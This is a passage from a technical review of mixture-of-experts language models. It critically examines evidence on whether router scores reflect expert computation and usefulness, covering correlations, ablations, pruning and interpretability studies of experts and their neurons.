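DeepSeekMoE provides the best evidence, because its 64 experts form 2,016 pairs per layer and the correlation is between 0.46 and 0.78 in every layer. Mixtral and Grok-1 have only 28 pairs per layer. Mixtral's correlation is positive in all but one layer. Grok-1's is mostly negative from the middle layers on and falls as low as −0.83, though squaring the correlations hides the change in sign. In the layers where it is negative, experts with similar rows tend to have dissimilar gate weights.

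Lo and colleagues suggest that gate vectors resemble router rows because a row helps determine which experts are active and a gate vector determines whether a neuron is active. But the derivation above predicts that up vectors should also resemble router rows, and Lo and colleagues found almost no resemblance. Averaging may explain the difference. Reversing the signs of both bₖ and dₖ leaves a neuron's output unchanged, so training favors neither sign, and the up vectors of an expert's many neurons largely cancel in the average. Gate vectors don't have this symmetry. The near-zero values for up vectors are therefore weak evidence against the theory.

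The method also never compares a row with the weights of its own expert. Rotating all experts' weights in the same way would preserve every pairwise cosine but could leave each row perpendicular to its own expert's gate vectors.

### Higher scores and stronger preactivations

Ahrac and colleagues tested this more directly by running text through a model, first using their billion-parameter model with bias-based balancing. For each selected expert, they compared the router logit with the average of SiLU(aₖ · x) over the expert's neurons and found a moderate correlation of 0.43. The reported p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸¹ is a poor measure of the correlation's reliability, because a single token supplies up to 54 related pairs (six experts in each of nine layers).

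They then ran 1,000 titles of English Wikipedia articles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the last token of each title, they recorded each selected expert's logit and the lengths of its gate and up preactivation vectors. To make experts comparable, they standardised the values within each layer and expert. In the two larger models, the median length of both vectors generally increased with the logit.

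The length of the expert's input vector x is a confound. Doubling x doubles every logit and every preactivation, so the two would rise together even if rows and neurons were unrelated. Normalisation only limits this effect, because the learned gains let the length of x vary between tokens. Any other property of a token that raises all logits and all preactivations would have the same effect. Ahrac and colleagues do not describe a control for input length in this test, and standardising within experts does not control for it.

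Their second comparison largely solves the problem. They computed the preactivations of the experts the router did not select and compared them with those of the selected experts for the same tokens. Both groups receive the same x, so its length can't explain the difference. The table shows the average difference, in standard deviations, with the number of layers where it is positive in brackets.

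| Model | Gate preactivations | Up preactivations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 (16 of 16) | +0.292 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 (48 of 48) | −0.014 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 (22 of 40) | +0.281 (39 of 40) |

Only OLMoE shows a clear difference for both kinds of preactivation. In Qwen3, up preactivations grow with the logit among selected experts but are no larger in selected than in unselected ones. This may be because some of the growth comes from properties of the token, such as the length of x, rather than from a match between the row and its expert.

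OLMoE's result also fits poorly with the idea that an auxiliary load-balancing loss breaks the link between routers and experts. Such a loss also updates the router rows of unselected experts but not their neurons, so the two should diverge. OLMoE's training used this kind of loss, yet OLMoE has the largest differences of the three models for both kinds of preactivation. This doesn't refute the idea, because the models differ in many other ways.

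The titles average just over three tokens, so almost a third of the tokens in the second comparison are the first in their sequence. The first position can behave very differently from the rest, as it did in Li and colleagues' analysis of OLMoE. Longer texts might therefore give different results.

The length of the gate vector is also only a rough measure of the expert's response, because very negative preactivations add to the length even though SiLU maps them to nearly zero.

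### The link peaks early in training

If shared updates create the link, it should be absent at the start of training and appear later. Ahrac and colleagues measured the correlation between logits and preactivation lengths in eleven OLMoE checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.22 million. The correlation for gate preactivations rose until step 20,000, while the correlation for up preactivations was already near its maximum at step 5,000. Both then declined but stayed positive.

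The peak therefore came in the first 2% of training. If rows and neurons simply kept accumulating the same tokens, we wouldn't expect the later decline. Perhaps both learn the same coarse distinctions early, and the neurons later learn finer ones that a single row cannot represent.

They also followed their own model from its random starting point to step 40,000, using average gate activations instead of preactivation lengths. The correlation again rose early and then fell. After the start, it stayed above the correlation for unselected experts and above that of a control that paired each row with a different expert from the same layer. A longer x would raise the logits and activations of mismatched pairs too, so the gap between the correlation and this second control suggests that the match between a row and its own expert matters, at least in this model.

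### Removing the row's direction from the expert's input

The correlations do not show whether experts use the component of the hidden state that the router responded to. To test this, Ahrac and colleagues removed it in one layer of OLMoE at a time. After the router had chosen the experts, each selected expert received

x′ = x − (r̂ᵢ · x) r̂ᵢ

where r̂ᵢ is its router row scaled to length 1. The selection and the routing weights in that layer stayed the same, so any change in the prediction had to come from the altered input. For comparison, they removed 32 other directions, derived from each expert's gate and up weights and perpendicular to its row. They measured the average loss over about 90,000 next-token predictions.

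In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the row's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did. These six layers show how much the results vary:

| Layer | Loss increase, row's direction | Loss increase, median control | Ratio | Rank of row's direction out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.0222 | 0.0005 | 48 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.0892 | 0.0016 | 54 | 2 |
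| 13 | −0.0017 | 0.0014 | n/a | 33 |
| 14 | 0.1276 | 0.0057 | 23 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.1778 | 0.1118 | 1.6 | 5 |

The row's direction is among the five most damaging to remove in 14 layers, but it does more harm than every control only in layer 14. A large ratio can also reflect a small effect. In layer 4, the increase of 0.022 raises perplexity by about 2%. In layer 15, removing the row's direction raises perplexity by 19%, but the median control raises it by 12%. In layer 13, removing the row's direction slightly improves the predictions, which is unexplained.

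The test shows that experts in most layers depend on this direction more than on a typical one. This may not be because each row is linked to its own expert, since the row's direction differs from the controls in two other ways. First, an expert runs because rᵢ · x is high, so the removed component is probably larger than it is for most controls. Second, if OLMoE's rows share a large average row, as the rows did in the billion-parameter model with an auxiliary loss, removing any one of them mostly removes the same direction. That direction could matter to all experts, and the controls avoid it because they are perpendicular to the row. Removing another expert's row from the input, or removing components of equal length, would separate these explanations.

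### Output norms

A strong response inside an expert need not produce a large output. Lo and colleagues measured output size directly by running all the experts in a layer on the same input, whether or not the router had selected them. They then compared the lengths of the output vectors with the router scores. They report that routers tend to select experts with larger outputs, but the strength of this tendency depends on the model.

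- In Mixtral, the expert with the largest output most often had the highest score. The same held all the way down the ranking, so the expert with the third-largest output most often had the third-highest score. The pattern also appeared in mathematical problems and program code.
- In DeepSeekMoE, the few experts with the largest outputs were most likely to have the highest scores. But the experts with the smallest outputs also had high scores more often than low ones.
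- In Grok-1, scores and output lengths tended to be inversely related.

Mixtral may be a special case. Its experts' weights resemble one another and those of the feed-forward network in an earlier model, Mistral 7B, so Lo and colleagues suspect that its developers made the experts by copying that network. The other two models started from random weights. Lo and colleagues suggest that Grok-1's result comes from its different activation function. Only about 25% of Grok-1's neurons had an activation above 0.001 in magnitude, compared with more than 99% in the other two models.

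These comparisons rank different experts on the same token without adjusting for each expert's usual output length. If the router often selects an expert whose outputs are large for every token, the same pattern would appear even if that expert's output length never depended on its score. Standardising within each expert, as Ahrac and colleagues did for preactivations, would remove this possibility.

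### How much the top-scoring expert contributes

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MOE LENS* that the expert with the highest routing weight accounts for most of the routed experts' contribution in DeepSeekMoE, as it should if routing weights reflect usefulness. The model normally runs six routed experts and two shared ones. They compared the hidden state after adding only the top expert's output with the hidden state after adding all six, and found a cosine similarity that reached 0.95 in some layers. When the model ran one routed expert instead of six, perplexity rose by only 5%.

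The cosine is weak evidence because both vectors contain the same hidden state from before the layer. If the top expert's output and the combined output were each 23% as long as that hidden state, and perpendicular both to it and to each other, the cosine between the two outputs would be 0, but adding the hidden state to each would raise it to 0.95. Comparing the outputs themselves would avoid the problem.

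The perplexity result is more informative because it measures an effect on the model's predictions. However, the model still had its shared experts, attention layers and residual stream, and it wasn't compared with a version that runs only the sixth-ranked expert or no routed expert. If those versions also lost only a little accuracy, the result would show that DeepSeekMoE can do without most of its routed computation, not that the router identifies the most useful expert. Chaudhari and colleagues also plot log perplexity, and if the 5% refers to that, perplexity itself rose by more.

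### Would other experts have done better?

A router's choice is good to the extent that other experts would have done worse. Yoon and colleagues tested the router's choices by changing the selected experts and measuring the effect on the next token. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. For each token in the last MoE layer, they added random noise to the logits of the 32 highest-scoring experts and selected the top eight, repeating this to get 32 alternative selections. For each selection, they recomputed the routing weights, ran the rest of the model and recorded the probability of the solution's next token.

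Tokens fall into three groups by their average probability under the alternatives: confident (above 0.9), ambiguous (above 0.5 and up to 0.9), and fragile (0.5 or below). The last column shows what a random ranking of the 33 selections would give.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% | |
| Router's selection is the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
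| Router's selection is in the best ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Probability with the router's selection | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% | |
| Probability with the best selection | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | |

The router's selection is often the best one on confident tokens, where the choice hardly matters, but almost never on fragile tokens, where the best alternative raises the probability by 20 percentage points on average. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is uninformative on fragile tokens.

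This conclusion is too strong. On fragile tokens, the router's selection ranks first less often than chance but in the top ten more often than chance. That would happen if it usually gave a middling probability while the noisy alternatives were scattered above and below it. Any selection is also easy to beat by taking the best of 32 alternatives after seeing the answer. The highest of 32 random draws from a bell curve is typically about two standard deviations above the average, so random variation with a standard deviation of about 10 points could produce a 20-point gap. The gap measures how much the choice of experts matters, but not how much a better router could gain, since a router has to choose before the next token is known.

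The probability of the next token is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. A solution can often continue correctly in several ways at a fragile token, but a selection of experts that favours another correct word counts as worse. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the model wrote a lucky token.

Similar patterns appeared in earlier layers, on other benchmarks and in three more models, but OLMoE is a partial exception. On fragile tokens, its router's selection was the best 6.4% of the time and among the best ten 59% of the time, both about twice the chance level. OLMoE's scores therefore contain some information about usefulness even on these tokens.

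The outputs of unselected experts never enter the prediction loss, so routers learn little during training about which of them would have helped. Router logits can therefore indicate the relative value of experts that usually run together but be unreliable for the rest.

A stronger test is whether a router can learn better choices that carry over to new problems. In one experiment, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, on high-loss tokens, to prefer the best sampled alternative over its current selection. The retrained models solved slightly more competition problems for most of the attempt counts tested, so some better selections were predictable in advance.

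It is less clear that the gains came from fragile tokens. On the original model's solutions, the new router's selection ranked first on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the next token in the fragile group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The two groups were not exactly the same, since each router generated its own alternatives, but the fall makes it hard to interpret the better ranking as evidence of better predictions.

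### Which experts can a model do without?

Pruning tests usefulness over a whole task instead of a single token. Engineers remove entire experts to save memory, and need a way to choose which ones. Janati and colleagues use how much the length of an expert's router row changes during brief extra training:

sᵢ = | ‖rᵢ after‖ − ‖rᵢ before‖ |

The method removes the experts with the lowest sᵢ in each layer from the original model and discards the extra training. It builds on a proof by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) that removing the experts whose row lengths change least preserves accuracy, though the proof covers only a simplified mixture of experts and full fine-tuning.

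The table shows the accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with one or four of the eight experts in every layer removed. The complete model scores 44.8%.

| How the experts were chosen | One removed | Four removed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in row length | 40.2% | 27.5% |
| Size of the weights | 43.9% | 15.9% |
| At random | 41.9% | 16.3% |

When half the experts are removed, the router-based method keeps far more accuracy than the two baselines. When only one is removed, choosing by weight size works better than the router-based method. Random choice also scores slightly higher, but that difference is within the 2.2 points that Janati and colleagues treat as the resolution of a single comparison. A small change in row length therefore does not reliably identify the most dispensable expert, though the method seems better at finding a group worth keeping.

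The results also held for a version of Qwen1.5-MoE with 20 experts per layer, fully fine-tuned on mathematics. When ten experts were removed from each layer, average accuracy on eleven benchmarks was 49.7% with the router-based method, 39.1% with selection by weight size and 4.4% with random selection.

None of this shows that experts with high router logits are useful, because the score measures a change in a parameter, not a preference for any token. The score can also miss large changes in routing. If a toy row changed from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0), it would respond to completely different tokens, but its score would be zero because its length would stay the same. Adding (0, 0, 1) to every toy row would not change the routing, but it would lengthen row 4 the most and make expert 4 look the most important. Centring the rows before measuring their lengths would solve this second problem.

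Other pruning methods come closer to testing whether scores and output sizes predict usefulness. REAP combines an expert's routing weight with the size of its output, and its developers report almost no loss after removing half the experts in models with up to a trillion parameters. An expert with a low weight and a small output changes the hidden state very little, so it makes sense that a model can often do without it. However, AIMER, which uses only the experts' own weights and never the router or any text, is competitive with both REAP and a method by Janati and colleagues. Janati and colleagues compare how much of the original accuracy each method keeps on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, after half of Mixtral's experts are removed. AIMER keeps 1.3 points more than their method, which keeps 2.1 points more than REAP, although the figures come from separate studies with different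 test software.

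## What happens inside an expert that routing does not show

The router selects which experts run, and each selected expert then computes its output using its own weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has about 4.7 million parameters, while its router row has only 2,048. Nothing requires the row to reflect what the expert computes, so experts with similar router rows can do different things.

### Same routing, different computation

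Suppose two experts in the toy layer have the same router row, (2, 0, 0). They get equal logits on every token, and equal routing weights whenever both run. Each expert has a single neuron whose gate and up vectors are both (1, 0, 0). For the state (1, 0.5, 3), both neurons have activation SiLU(1) × 1 = 0.73. If the first neuron's output vector is (0, 0, 1) and the second's is (0, 0, −1), one expert raises the third coordinate and the other lowers it by the same amount. Examining the router could not reveal this difference, because the two experts have identical rows, logits and selections.

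A single expert can also treat two groups of tokens differently. The states (1, 0.5, 3) and (1, 0.5, −3) differ only in the router-blind coordinate, so they run the same experts with the same weights. Suppose expert 1 has these two neurons:

| Gate vector | Up vector | Output vector | Activation for (1, 0.5, 3) | Activation for (1, 0.5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2.86 | −0.14 |
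| (0, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | −0.14 | 2.86 |

The expert writes (2.86, −0.14, 0) for the first state and (−0.14, 2.86, 0) for the second. If the first group were words for injuries and the second names of electronic parts, this expert would do two unrelated jobs.

An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons with two input vectors each, so it can respond to as many as 1,536 of the input's 2,048 dimensions, whereas the router can respond to at most 128. Ye and colleagues found more information about language, token identity and position in the component of the input that the router cannot respond to than in the component it can. Experts receive that information even in layers where the router hardly responds to it.

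Attention and shared experts also run regardless of what the router chooses. A routed expert may partly correct or cancel a shared expert's output, and this would not show in the router's scores.

### Are neurons inside experts easier to interpret?

Neurons in dense models, which have one feed-forward network per layer, are often polysemantic. There is a theoretical reason to expect neurons in experts to be less so. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained toy networks to compress and rebuild vectors of independent features. Features stored in different experts could not interfere with each other, and superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. However, the dense network stored more features and usually rebuilt its input more accurately. In that paper, "monosemantic" means only that features overlap little, so a feature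 can still involve many neurons.

Herbst and colleagues tested single neurons in real models. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as nouns, function calls in code and subscripts in LaTeX. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained probes to detect it from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons in one dense layer or one expert. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model may have a neuron dedicated to it. Herbst and colleagues report the F1 score of the best layer for each concept and, in the MoE models, of the best expert.

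Probes on a single expert neuron often scored close to the maximum, while probes on the dense models needed more neurons. OLMoE did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that run a smaller share of their experts also did better. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

The comparison favours experts, though, because the probe for an expert uses only the tokens routed to it, and these may no longer be half positive. If 95% of an expert's tokens are nouns, always answering "noun" gives an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. In a dense layer, where half the tokens are nouns, the same strategy gives 0.67. Choosing the highest-scoring expert for each concept favours experts with such unbalanced inputs. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already filtered the tokens, but they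 do not mention rebalancing them.

Second, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts from which to pick the best, while the dense Qwen3-4B has only 36 layers. The average Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 80 for testing, so some experts would score well by luck. Both problems get worse as routing becomes sparser, so they could also produce the trend across models. Rebalancing each expert's tokens and choosing the best expert on separate data would show how much of the advantage is real.

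Even a fair success with one neuron would show only that an expert contains a good detector for the concept. The expert's other neurons could still be polysemantic.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied outputs instead of neurons. They trained small models and had a language model describe when each coordinate of a feed-forward layer's output is large. They tested the descriptions on new passages and corrected for descriptions that would fit other coordinates equally well. The standard MoE model scored 0.268, lower than the dense model's 0.375. The MoE model's neurons can still be more readable, because each neuron belongs to one expert, while all selected experts write to the same output coordinates. When each expert could write to only one coordinate of its own, the score rose to 0.523, but that model predicted text less well than the standard MoE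 model. Each score comes from a single trained model.

### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts in a short phrase. Since a selected expert may write almost nothing, they ranked 32-token passages by the largest update that the expert made to any token's hidden state:

score = max over tokens of pᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

They ran about 2 million tokens through OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B and kept each expert's 40 highest-scoring passages. They gave 20 of these to the language model Gemini 3 Flash, along with the words that the expert's output promoted according to the logit lens, and had it write a label of 3 to 12 words. To score the label, they had the same model judge whether it fitted each of ten remaining passages and ten passages from other experts in the layer.

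Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. According to the labels, one OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another completes role-playing game jargon, and a Qwen3 expert handles Iran's administrative geography. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks rather than specializing in broad domains or simply processing particular tokens.

They also compared the tokens each expert receives with the tokens its output promotes. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how far each expert's distribution over clusters differs from the layer's average. A score of 0 means no difference, and 1 means no overlap. These are the results for three OLMoE experts:

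| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer but promotes a narrow set. The expert for names receives unusual tokens but promotes a fairly ordinary mix. Counting the tokens routed to an expert can therefore miss a specialised output. It can also miss specialised routing, because the counts leave out context. For example, the role-playing expert mostly processes words such as "and" and "of" in texts about games, and the router may well be responding to that context.

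The higher scores with 5,000 clusters don't clearly support Herbst and colleagues' claim that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. Merging clusters can never increase this measure of difference, so finer clusters will tend to give higher scores for any expert. Even an expert for biology in general would probably score higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. A better test would compare real experts with simulated specialists in broad domains.

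Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels of 30 OLMoE experts predict the experts' effects. They generated sentences in which an expert should run on one word and promote another. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word's score. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is among the top eight. The result mainly shows that the labels can predict when an expert runs, on sentences written to fit those labels. Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they calculated the contributions from the experts' outputs and did not remove any expert.

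### One task or many topics?

This picture seems to conflict with the superposed specialisation proposed in *RouterInterp*, in which each expert handles many unrelated topics. Some of the conflict is only in the wording, since a single task such as closing brackets comes up in texts on many subjects. *RouterInterp* also allows that both findings could be true, since an expert could store its features separately even if the router sends it a mixture of unrelated ones.

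The scores are harder to reconcile. Herbst and colleagues found that their labels mostly scored above 0.8, but labels made with the same method averaged 0.31 in *RouterInterp*. Differences between models do not explain the gap, because both studies include OLMoE.

Part of the drop comes from the mix of test passages. A label that fits 80% of an expert's passages and also fits 20% of other passages has an F1 of 0.80 when tested on ten of each. On 15 passages from the expert and 85 others, the mix used in *RouterInterp*, its F1 is 0.55.

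The choice of passages probably explains much of the rest. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested their labels on each expert's 40 strongest passages out of about 62,500. An OLMoE expert runs on about one token in eight, so it also processes many tokens on which its effect is weaker. *RouterInterp* drew its test passages from all the tokens routed to the expert and told its judge to reject loose matches. About 19% of the OLMoE labels then scored exactly zero because they were too narrow.

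Some labels were too narrow even in the original test. One described an OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the expert also promoted ordinary action verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the label fitted only one of its ten test passages.

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in which of an expert's uses researchers count and how they score the labels. The short labels seem to describe an expert's strongest effects fairly well, but they are poor summaries of everything it processes. This favours superposed specialisation as an account of routing. It doesn't show that the expert performs a different operation for each topic, because the features in *RouterInterp* describe only the expert's input.

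Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied the outputs directly. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The activation of each active feature is a linear function of the layer's output, so it splits exactly into a constant and one contribution from each selected expert:

pⱼ (w · Eⱼ(x))

where w is the vector that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. In layer 30, the largest contribution averaged 51% of the positive total, while the largest routing weight averaged only 23%. The expert with the highest routing weight is therefore not necessarily the one that produces a given feature.

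Part of this concentration is automatic, because the largest of eight varying numbers is always above their average. If the eight contributions were independent draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total. Each expert's average share is stronger evidence of concentration. Over 1.5 billion tokens, 62% of the features in layer 30 had exactly one expert with an average share of at least 20%.

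Zhuo and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 describe a sample of the features that each expert dominates. In layer 30, one expert's features were mainly about Java and Android programming, another's about web pages, and another's about geography and weather. They conclude that experts specialise in subjects narrower than domains such as code. But the average expert dominates about 9,000 features, and the published word clouds show only the most common words in the feature descriptions. An expert with one main theme and thousands of unrelated features would produce similar word clouds, so these results are compatible with both sides of the dispute.

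In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that the specialised unit is the neuron. In six models, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the layer's output on texts from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and compared the top 6.25% between samples. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%.

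Most experts contained important neurons for several domains, but in unequal proportions, and routing favoured the domains with the most such neurons in an expert. This could explain why some studies find experts with a preferred domain while others find no clear boundaries. The domain also seems to affect which neurons matter inside an expert. Two samples from the same domain shared 22 to 40 percentage points more of their important neurons than using the same experts would explain. Neurons that are important for every kind of text would also raise this figure, but the low overlap between domains suggests they are a minority.

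Zhou and colleagues also found that the ranking of neurons can change considerably while the routing stays nearly constant. They looked for this pattern in pairs of successive OLMoE checkpoints where no more than 5% of the tokens moved between experts. Of 240 such cases, 209 showed the same pattern on new text. Stable routing therefore does not guarantee that the experts' computation has settled, though these figures do not measure how common the pattern is, because the cases were selected for it.

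### A separate dictionary for each expert

Bistras and Johnson, who gave each expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary, compared this with three other ways of assigning dictionaries. The layer runs eight routed experts per token, and each expert's dictionary has 512 features, of which at most four can be active at a time. One version of the dictionaries rebuilt an expert's output from that same output. The other, called a transcoder, had to predict the output from the expert's input. The scores are the share of variance explained:

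| Dictionaries | How the layer assigns them | Features available per token | Rebuilding outputs | Predicting outputs from inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 with 512 features | By expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| 8 with 8,192 features | By routing rank | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| 8 with 512 features | By routing rank | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| 128 with 512 features | By expert, reshuffled for each text | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

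The first control has as many features in total as the dictionaries for single experts but assigns them by routing rank. The expert with the highest routing weight always uses the first dictionary, the next uses the second, and so on. This makes sixteen times as many features available for each token, but the result is still worse. The second control has the same number of features available for each token as the main method but far fewer in total. In the third, the reshuffling prevents any dictionary from adapting to a particular expert.

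In both tasks, the worst training run of the single-expert dictionaries beat the best run of every control. The reshuffled control was unlikely to do well in the prediction task, because all the selected experts receive the same input, and that input alone doesn't indicate which expert's output to predict. The controls based on rank have a milder form of the same problem. The large margins in this task therefore mainly confirm that experts compute different functions of the same input.

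Knowing which expert produced an output also narrows down what the output can be, because each expert can write only to a subspace of at most 704 dimensions within the 2,816-dimensional space. A dictionary used for only one expert can concentrate on that subspace, which would contain only a quarter of a random vector's squared length on average. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the advantage comes from this. Knowing the expert would help less if the experts' subspaces overlap heavily, and *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* reports substantial overlap in six MoE architectures.

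They also propose a simpler baseline that they have not yet run, which keeps the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output. It needs no training, and if it did as well as a learned dictionary, interpreting the neurons directly might be enough.

Bistras and Johnson did not test whether the features are interpretable, whether the dictionaries preserve the model's predictions, or whether the features are causally faithful. Nearly half of the variance remains unexplained even in the easier task, and the missing part could matter to later layers. The results come from one layer after a short training run, and the researchers had already used the evaluation texts while developing the method.

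### What a full account of one expert would require

A full account of an expert would have to establish when it runs, which depends on every router row in the layer and any balancing offsets, not just the expert's own row. It would then have to describe the complete hidden states that reach the expert, including the components that don't affect routing, and show which neurons or features respond to those states and what these neurons or features write.

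Explaining how the OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets would require finding the neurons that detect an open bracket and checking that their output vectors raise the probability of a closing one. The other selected experts also write to the hidden state, so the explanation would need evidence that they do not cancel this effect. For an expert in an early layer, it would also need to cover how later layers use the output.

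Switching off the bracket neurons should then make closing brackets less likely while leaving unrelated predictions mostly unchanged. A broader test of the account would be to replace the whole expert with a transcoder, which should raise the model's loss much less than removing the expert does.

The account would also need to cover what else the expert does. An OLMoE expert processes about one token in eight on average, and this one receives nearly the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer, so closing brackets can hardly be most of its work.
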